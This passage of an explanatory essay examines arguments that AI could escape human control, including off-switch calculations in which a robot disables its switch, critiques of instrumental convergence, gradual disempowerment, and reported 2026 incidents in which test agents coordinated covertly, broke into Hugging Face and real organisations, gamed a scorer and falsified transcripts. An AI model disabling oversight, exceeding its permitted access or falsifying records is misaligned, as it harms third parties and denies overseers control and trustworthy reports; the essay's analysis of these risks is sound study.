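The same arithmetic can also favour obedience. Suppose people have a probability *d* of catching the robot tampering with the switch, and turn it off immediately if they do. Tampering is then worth 9 − 10*d*, which is less than 7 if *d* is above 0.2, so the robot leaves the switch alone. But it obeys only because it might get caught, and it would tamper as soon as it found itself unobserved. Bostrom similarly warns that a machine that cooperates with people to get more digits of pi would turn on them at once if it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity.

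Giving the machine a modest goal may not help. Bostrom imagines one that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can count them again to be more certain, then test whether they meet the specification, then gather resources for further tests. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking carries no penalty and the machine has no other goal, it has no reason to stop. Designers who anticipated this particular problem could solve it with a deadline or a small penalty for each check.

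Survival may matter less to software than to people. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, as long as the other copies pursue the same goal. Bostrom therefore considers preserving its goals more fundamental than survival.

### Would doubt make a machine accept the off switch?

The robot in the example knows exactly what it is trying to achieve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game instead features a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan without giving her a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

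Suppose there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −20.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if she knows whether the plan is good and stops it when it is bad.

The robot does best by leaving the off switch alone, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human chooses rationally, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision, and does strictly better if it is unsure whether the plan is good. This works only because her choice depends on whether the plan is good. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the robot would learn nothing and would have no reason to leave itself exposed.

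The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that its plan is good. If it puts the chance at 99%, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9. People also make mistakes, so suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Best option without the human | Value of waiting | Waiting is best if her error rate is below |
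|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |

The confident robot would bypass a person who is wrong one time in twenty. Sometimes it should, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. However, a robot that is confident and mistaken would also bypass a competent engineer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to assume a simple pattern of human error, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any degree of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

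A more basic limitation is that the off-switch game assumes the robot's goal is already to do what is best for the human. Doubt about what that is makes the robot cautious, because it might act against her interests. A paperclip maximiser could be just as unsure what people want, but this would affect its choices only when it needed to predict who might interfere. The game therefore offers a promising design for a machine that shares our aims but may misunderstand them, and no protection from a machine with different aims.

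### From useful to inevitable

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates two claims that people often conflate: that power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, and that the agent will actually pursue power. The second does not follow from the first and is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one of them. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that the agent cares so little about the consequences that it would pursue power even if this completely disempowered humanity.

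Suppose the first robot, the one with a task worth 10, also puts a value of 3 on not defying its operators. Disabling the switch is now worth 9 − 3 = 6, less than the 7 it expects if it accepts the 30% risk of a shutdown, so it leaves the switch alone. This one scruple would keep it under control even if its final goal were as strange as counting grains of sand. But if the task is worth 100, accepting the risk is worth 70 and disabling the switch is worth 100 − 1 − 3 = 96. A scruple of fixed size fails when the stakes are high enough, which is when people need it most. To prevent this, the scruple would have to grow with the stakes or rule out some actions regardless of the stakes.

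The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis in 2024 by working out what rational agents would tend to do if their desires were picked at random. He found that they would lean towards options that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more choices later. He found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the thesis gives at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe.

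Developers do not pick goals at random, so the danger could be smaller or larger than Gallow's result suggests. They try to instil decent goals, but they also train agents to finish long, difficult tasks, which favours agents that keep going and use whatever access they can find.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that it predicts much. Often one cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, a large budget might be more useful than a large audience to a machine that builds factories, but less useful to one that spreads a message. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, it is more informative about a superintelligence,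 whose behaviour nobody can observe in advance, than about current systems.

### Is the wish to dominate only human?

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have argued that people who fear a machine takeover are attributing a human trait to machines. Humans evolved by competing with one another, and many want to dominate others as a result. Computers did not evolve that way, so there is no reason to expect them to want to dominate anyone, however intelligent they become.

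Bostrom agrees that machines need not have human motives. He borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described old science fiction magazine covers that showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The covers assumed that a giant insect would share the artist's tastes. But Bostrom's thesis does not depend on machines wanting to dominate. The robot with the switch has no such wish and would be happy to be off, other things being equal. It disables the switch because that option scores higher, 9 rather than 7.

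Pinker and LeCun are right that it matters whether a machine wants power for its own sake or only as a means. A person who loves power will hold on to it even when it is useless or harmful to him, whereas a machine that wants power only as a means should give it up once it hinders the machine's goals more than it helps. That makes the machine easier to influence. This is less clear for language models, because they learn from the writing of people who do compete for status. They can also learn to act like unpleasant characters from that writing, as GPT-4o did after Betley and colleagues trained it on sabotaged code.

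### Control without outsmarting the machine

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that debates like these pay too much attention to intelligence. In their view, a system is dangerous because of the power people give it, and institutions can limit that power without outthinking the system, by restricting its permissions, monitoring and auditing it, and installing automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that a system pursuing its goals as crudely as a paperclip maximiser would fail in many small ways long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

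The arithmetic partly supports them, since a 20% chance of getting caught was enough to make the robot obey. But their approach requires institutions that pay attention and that people still control.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe how people might lose control of their institutions. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work and cooperation. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do this work better or more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to consider what people want.

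People could lose power over their government even if every machine obeys its owner. Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. It then has a strong interest in keeping workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If machines replace those workers, the government comes to depend on the companies that own the machines. People can still vote, but they can no longer strike, and if machines also do the policing, there are no human officers to refuse an order.

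Others had described parts of this process before. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who suggested in 2019 that machine learning would make people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could lead to a slow catastrophe. A police force that uses AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, for instance, might end up discouraging victims from reporting them. Critch and Russell (2023) emphasised competition. Companies automate to act faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those respond faster too. Eventually there might be enough automated industries to sustain an economy without people, and in this scenario humanity dies out.

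This version of the fear does not depend on step 2 of the popular argument. People could lose the power to direct their own affairs even if every AI system involved had admirable values or simply did as its owner asked.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this sort for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose their influence. This is open to doubt, because AI development depends on chip factories, power stations, investors and reasonably stable governments, which a society in serious trouble might lack. People who are losing their jobs may also vote for change while their votes still count. However, each step would look like an ordinary gain in efficiency, so it is hard to say when they would object.

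### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release. In his summary of the same investigation, which has the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

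According to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents gained extensive access to Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, and agents then turned to OpenAI's internal network, where they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The next day, staff connected the activity with the break-in, which Hugging Face had already announced. OpenAI reports that its products and customer data were unaffected.

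The attack achieved nothing for the agents. Greenblatt recounts that they had already found a way to work out the correct answer to any task within four hours. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so they already had what they needed to pass.

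Many of them were also attempting tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

### What the agents were after

Investigators looked for the agents' motives in the reasoning that these models write out before they act. As in Payne's war games, this reasoning may not reveal the real causes of their actions. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, obtained about 1,300 transcripts and had language models classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could give several reasons.

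| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To restart the program that their task depended on | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

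The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of these agents, and solutions or earlier records for about 30%. OpenAI puts more emphasis on solutions, calling the search for them a primary driver of the incident. METR found the two motives hard to separate in many cases and did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

METR found that agents often wrote in their transcripts that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is evidence against what Fortune (2026) suggested in July, that the models may not even have thought of what they were doing as cheating. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

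Some agents refused. One described the attack as "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Others took part but would not do certain things. When an agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed it as manipulation of a real person, although both were probably involved in the hacking. METR concluded that ethical concerns rarely restricted what the agents did. Only about three to six considered alerting a human, and none did.

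Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. The falsifications METR found were small tests meant to fool the scorer. Signs of wanting to deceive humans were rare and weak. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that learns to falsify records for a scorer has also learned to falsify them for any person who reads them. METR could not rule out having missed more sophisticated cases.

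### Bad values, carelessness or a bad test?

The test was badly arranged. It included unsolvable tasks, let supposedly isolated agents communicate through a shared service, and lacked the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This suggests that the agents' conduct depended heavily on the setting.

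But a bad test cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose a trainee locksmith breaks into his examiner's house to find out how she will mark the exam, knowing that this is wrong. He bears her no ill will, and the exam may have been unfair. We would still say his values were flawed, because he cared too little about her property compared with passing. Similarly, the agents expressed familiar human scruples in their written reasoning but gave them little weight compared with completing the task.

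OpenAI traced part of the problem to training. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of the system that were off limits, and the training rewarded them for it. Unauthorised communication between agents also rose over the run. This suggests that the agents gave too little weight to the limits on their conduct because of how OpenAI trained them, rather than because machines must lack human ethics. However, OpenAI was examining its own work, and METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour.

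Some of what happened fits the instrumental convergence thesis well. Agents collected login details, computing resources and information that they did not need for their own tasks, because these might be useful to the group. As Pinker and LeCun would expect, none of the motives in METR's classification was a wish to rule over people, but the agents still did considerable damage.

Self-preservation was less prominent than the simple version of the thesis suggests. Some agents deliberately risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer worked. This is compatible with Bostrom's view that software values its goals more than the survival of one copy. But the agents did not protect their goals very well either. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so after another agent told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists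 adopting other agents' goals as one of the four main patterns of misbehaviour, along with cheating for rewards, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks and communicating without permission.

METR's evidence is better than a company's account of itself, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on language models, which are often unreliable, to read most of the material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR accepted no payment, but it used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis. It also acknowledges that it made some decisions about the text partly to keep companies willing to invite outside investigators.

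### Warnings that came too early

The incident partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning and flag dangerous behaviour, but had not used them in this test. It later ran its current monitors on the records and found that they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, but ordinary precautions would probably have stopped the agents even if they did not share human ethics.

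Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or did not act on them. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service. Security staff rebuilt the service and in the process wiped the agents' message board, but the people in charge did not realise what the board had been. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

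The agents' abilities mattered as well. OpenAI had tested the barriers around them, but the agents got through by combining several weaknesses that nobody had known about. Institutions can't plan for escape routes they haven't imagined, and more capable systems are likely to find more of them.

People stopped the agents and regained control of the affected systems, so this was not loss of control in the strict sense. It was closer to Wiener's case of the operator who learns too late that he should have used the off switch.

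### Three breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs (Chan, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet in three cases and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

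Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and dates the earliest incident to April. All three models had wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments.

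On this account, the test arrangements were mostly to blame. If an agent is told to break into practice computers and has good reason to think it can reach only practice computers, breaking into a real one does not reveal bad values. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, often wrote that Hugging Face was off limits. The Claude models' share of the blame depends on whether they saw signs that the systems were real and continued anyway.

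The mistake is also worrying because a model that takes a real company for part of an exercise could cause serious harm while faithfully following its instructions. A model advising a government might similarly treat a real crisis as a war game. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a low rate, about one in 47,000, but Anthropic learned of the first about three months after it happened, and only because a competitor's announcement prompted it to look.

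The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more similar incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to keep systematic records of them and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the motives behind the worst ones and how training produced them. Without such investigations, outsiders will find it difficult to tell whether an incident resulted from a badly configured test or a badly trained model.

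### The pauses that followed

Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, as soon as it found signs that a model might have reached the internet. The company also temporarily halted AI training and reorganised to prevent further breaches, according to the OECD. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It used the pause to strengthen and test the security of its research systems.

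Meanwhile, OpenAI began requiring monitoring of models' reasoning whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. It also began work on training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, and to stop or ask for help when a task appears impossible. Training agents to stop or ask for help directly addresses the robot's calculation, because an agent rewarded for reporting an impossible task has less to gain by exceeding its permitted limits.

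The pauses are evidence that people can still correct AI systems. Two leading developers stopped valuable work, and the systems did not prevent them. But each company made the decision itself, after the damage had occurred, and a company further behind its competitors might have decided differently.

Speed is a harder problem. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In July, hundreds of agents switched to attacking Hugging Face within hours of the first successful exploit, and future agents will probably be faster. OpenAI eventually wants a shutdown procedure for severe cases that needs no human, so people would be relying on one automated system to switch off another.

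## Does the wording of the claim change what people believe?

In a study of 815 Americans, describing AI in human-like terms had little or no immediate effect on what people believed, although openly alarming articles changed some of their views. Critics say human-like wording misleads the public about AI. For example, a reporter could write that AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which makes the agents sound independent. It would also be true to write that OpenAI ran a badly secured test that broke into Hugging Face, which makes clear that a company was in charge.

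### How a few words change the claim

Cautious and bold versions of the claim about losing control can look almost the same. The article *Extinction of the human species* cautiously says that a highly capable AI system that was not fully aligned might treat human oversight as an obstacle, and might then do things that lead to human extinction. If each "might" means a 30% chance, the chance of both is 9%. Changing both to "will" raises it to 100%.

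A hedge can also disappear when one writer quotes another. Wilks quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and then "strikes" once it is strong enough. Bostrom wrote the passage to define a scenario he calls the treacherous turn, but Wilks presents it as Bostrom's core prediction. A reader who sees only the quotation cannot tell that it was written as a definition.

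The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a conditional claim. The probability that superintelligence kills everyone is the probability that somebody builds it, multiplied by the probability that everyone then dies. The title puts the second probability at 100% and leaves the first open. Someone who thinks governments will ban superintelligence could agree with the title and still expect humanity to survive.

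Dropping the word "some" has a similar effect. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is true even though most do not, and "machines lack human ethics" can sound true for the same reason. But the evidence comes from particular systems in particular settings. In Payne's war games, two copies of GPT-5.2 avoided nuclear war for 40 turns while other models escalated, and a few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face.

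"We will lose control" doesn't specify who has control now. OpenAI's staff could direct and stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but Hugging Face's staff and the public could not. For most people, losing control to AI would mean that a company or government they barely influence had lost it. That could still be a disaster for them, but the word "we" makes the present arrangement sound more democratic than it is.

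The term "existential risk" is ambiguous. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that writers on both sides use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" risk interchangeably. Philosophers often count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, while most of the public debate is about extinction. Two people who both put "existential risk" at 10% may therefore be estimating the chances of different outcomes.

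### Killer robots and official names

In the film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robots. People cite the film both to warn about AI and to make such warnings sound silly. It suggests that the danger would come from armed robots that hate people, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no bodies and were mostly trying to pass a test. In the 1991 sequel, however, the network attacks because its operators try to switch it off, which fits Omohundro's argument rather well.

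Wilks makes the comparison more seriously, arguing that science fiction helped revive the idea of superintelligence and that Bostrom's scenario closely resembles the story of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL is good at everything and has a fixed goal that the crew don't know about. The resemblance may explain why the scenario comes to mind so easily, but it isn't evidence for or against the scenario. Wilks himself says that H. G. Wells and Jules Verne were often wrong and sometimes right.

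Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI, argued in 2019 that each of the main hopes in these stories comes with a matching fear. For example, the hope that machines will give people power over others comes with the fear that the machines will rise up. If they are right, stories about machines rebelling are partly about what people want from machines.

Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought popular stories polarised opinion and distracted the public from what AI can currently do. One of them praised the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, but warned that a risk that is easy to talk about is not necessarily the greatest one. This worry is reasonable, but the interviews recorded only what experts believe about the public.

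The vocabulary of these books has now reached government. In September 2026, according to Axios, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A few days later, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors at companies whose current systems are not superintelligent by the usual definition. The name could make the danger seem more real or make "superintelligence" another word for AI.

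### Five sets of articles

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans with no background in computer science through an online panel. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading one of five packets of articles. They excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 of 900 responses.

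Each packet contained seven to eight pages of excerpts from three published articles. Two packets explained large language models and two explained recommendation systems, such as Netflix's. For each subject, the researchers edited the same neutral articles into a human-like version and a plain one. They changed verbs associated with people and whether AI was acting or people were using it. For example, "AI is crafting content" could become "AI is being used to produce content". One human-like article said nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

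The fifth packet was openly alarming, and the researchers did not change its wording. It contained a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive. The researchers used this packet to check whether one reading session could change anyone's views at all.

The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, replacement of human workers, the effectiveness of safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. The table gives average scores for two of these topics, on five-point scales. A higher score means more agreement that people may lose control, or a more positive view of AI's effect on society.

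| Packet | Readers | Loss of control, before and after | Effect on society, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | 3.17, 2.88 | 2.20, 2.33 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | 3.23, 2.81 | 1.84, 1.97 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | 3.19, 2.44 | 2.13, 2.23 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | 3.18, 2.49 | 2.05, 2.09 |
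| Alarming articles | 97 | 3.21, 3.07 | 2.25, 1.85 |

To interpret the changes, Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor for an effect = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

A Bayes factor of 5 means that the data are five times more probable if the effect exists than if it doesn't. The reciprocal gives the factor for no effect. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence, one above 10 is strong evidence, and anything between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence.

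When Hou and colleagues combined the two subjects, 12 of the 13 outcomes suggested that human-like wording made no difference. The Bayes factor for no effect on fear of losing control was 7.14, so someone who had thought an effect and no effect equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at about 88%. For the language-model packets alone, the factor was only 1.94, which is inconclusive, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of AI that most current worry is about.

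These factors also depend on the researchers' assumption that a typical effect would be about half a point on a five-point scale. Evidence against an effect of that size does not rule out a much smaller one.

### What the alarming articles changed

The alarming packet, which described machines seeking power and blackmailing executives, lowered people's opinion of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points (Bayes factor 147,324) and their confidence in safety testing by 0.32 points (Bayes factor 36.87). Oddly, given what they had read, it did not clearly make them more afraid of losing control. The Bayes factor for a change in that fear was 0.68, which is inconclusive.

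Agreement fell in all five groups, probably because people rated different statements after reading, and these were harder to accept. Before reading, they rated mild statements, such as that humans may become overly reliant on AI for important decisions. Afterwards they rated stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI systems off.

Comparing the groups avoids this problem, because everyone answered the same questions and the researchers assigned the packets at random. All five groups started at nearly the same level. Those who read the alarming articles finished at 3.07, higher than any other group, while those who read neutral articles about language models finished at about 2.85, so the alarming articles may well have increased the fear. But Hou and colleagues report no test of this difference, and with only 97 readers in the alarming group, some of it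 could be chance.

The same comparison suggests that the subject of an article matters more than its style. Agreement fell about 0.37 points further among people who read about recommendation systems than among those who read about language models. Human-like wording made a difference of 0.12 points for language models and 0.06 points in the opposite direction for recommendation systems. Perhaps people fear a takeover less just after reading about a service like Netflix.

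People also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading. Those who had read the alarming articles used more human-like language the second time. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but their factor of 2.67 is inconclusive by their own standard.

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only immediate effects on English-speaking Americans from a panel that does not represent the population, and that they did not vary the order of some questions. Human-like wording might have an effect after years of exposure, or one too small to detect in a sample of 815. Two earlier studies they cite also found no overall effect of human-like or trust-related wording on how people judged AI products.

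The experiment did not test most of the wording in the popular argument. No participant read "will" in place of "may", or "OpenAI" in place of "we". Those changes alter what a sentence claims, so they could have a larger effect than a change of verb that leaves the claim roughly the same.

### An evening at Harvard

Live persuasion can also change people's views. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on his book. He then had a 35-minute conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of 89 people who were surveyed both before and after the event.

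The median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 61% of people chose the same range both times. A third chose a higher range the second time, and 7% chose a lower one.

Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Newcomers may have learned the most, or they may have been the easiest to sway because they had heard fewer replies to the argument. Ten experts are too few to support a conclusion about experts in general.

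The attendees had chosen to come to an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study also had no control group. Some attendees may have raised their estimates because they had just listened politely to a speaker who held that view, or because thinking about any disaster for an hour makes it seem more likely. Comparing them with people who attended a talk against Soares's position would help separate these explanations. The speaker also co-wrote the study, although the paper reports its weaknesses openly.

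The survey asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so an answer of 70% was an estimate of the chance of disaster under that assumption, not the overall chance. Someone who expected governments to step in could have given that answer and still been fairly hopeful.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly complained that focusing only on existential threats takes attention away from things that matter now. If they are right, even a true warning could do harm by distracting people from biased hiring software or fake pornography.

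Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three experiments, two with only Americans and one with Americans and Britons. Some people read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across topics.

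The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

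One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The paper's title says that talk of extinction does "not distract", but the more cautious wording in its text, that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, is more accurate.

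People can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but a legislature with limited time or a charity with one grant has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that institutions have not been distracted either, pointing out that California's governor signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They are not neutral, since one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. Their example is also weaker now, because California has since adopted Senate Bill 53, which does address catastrophic risks. But a state that passes a law about future dangers can still pass others about present ones, and some measures help with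 both. For example, a rule requiring companies to report serious incidents would be useful whether the incident involved a biased system or an escaped agent.

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to *Nature* in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk. His title refers to the risk-management principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. This principle supports spending something on the risk of extinction, but it cannot settle how much, which is what the two sides compete over.

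News coverage could distract people more than a single set of headlines does, because they see it every day. Hoes and Gilardi cite an analysis of British headlines about ChatGPT as evidence that alarmist coverage often raises existential themes. Hou and colleagues cite several studies that found that writing about AI, including in the media, regularly describes it in human-like terms. Studies like these measure what journalists write, so researchers would have to follow the same people for months to learn how the coverage affects them.

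### Are the warnings a form of advertising?

Some critics think that warnings about powerful AI help the companies that sell it. In 2021, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's exaggerated claims and presents them as dangers. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta's investors like to hear that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta has built a mind-control ray is repeating the company's sales pitch.

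The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar charge in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that people who predict doom and people who predict paradise both assume that the technology is enormously powerful. According to Scroll.in's summary, they think this faith dominates the debate and lets technology companies keep control of AI's future. A 2025 net.wars review of the book reports their complaint that advocates of AI safety use "fake scenarios", such as the paperclip maximiser, to frighten people.

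The charge has some force, because a company that says its product might one day overpower humanity also implies that the product is remarkably capable. Vinsel's criticism also extends beyond people who predict doom. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* describes his later complaint that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, and neglect those already doing damage.

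Swoboda and colleagues reply that there is no evidence that warnings caused the boom in AI investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry. They add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. The last point is less convincing, since a large company might welcome strict rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

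Many of the people who have given this warning had nothing to sell. Butler, Turing and Wiener wrote before there was an AI industry. Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Academics and civil society figures signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside the heads of AI companies. But few people in this debate are completely disinterested. Soares, Bender and Hanna all have books to promote.

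Commercial motives can also lead AI companies either to warn of disaster or to dismiss it. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, which was also developing AI, was sceptical of speculative predictions about the technology and said that its current problems deserved full attention. Knowing that a speaker works for an AI company therefore does not show whether the speaker is right.

A speaker's motive affects how much their warning should change someone's beliefs. Suppose a company would warn of a danger 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. Its warning is 1.33 times as likely if the danger is real, so it should move someone who thought the danger 50% likely to only about 57%. Suppose an independent scientist would give the same warning 50% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. That warning is five times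 as likely if the danger is real, so it should move the same person from 50% to about 83%. If the company would give the warning whether or not the danger were real, its warning is not evidence for or against the danger.

A speaker's motives matter much less when others can check the evidence or reasoning behind a claim. A financial interest in the claim is a reason to check it before acting on it. Anyone can examine Bostrom's reasoning without knowing who paid him, and METR could read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents without taking OpenAI's word for what they did.
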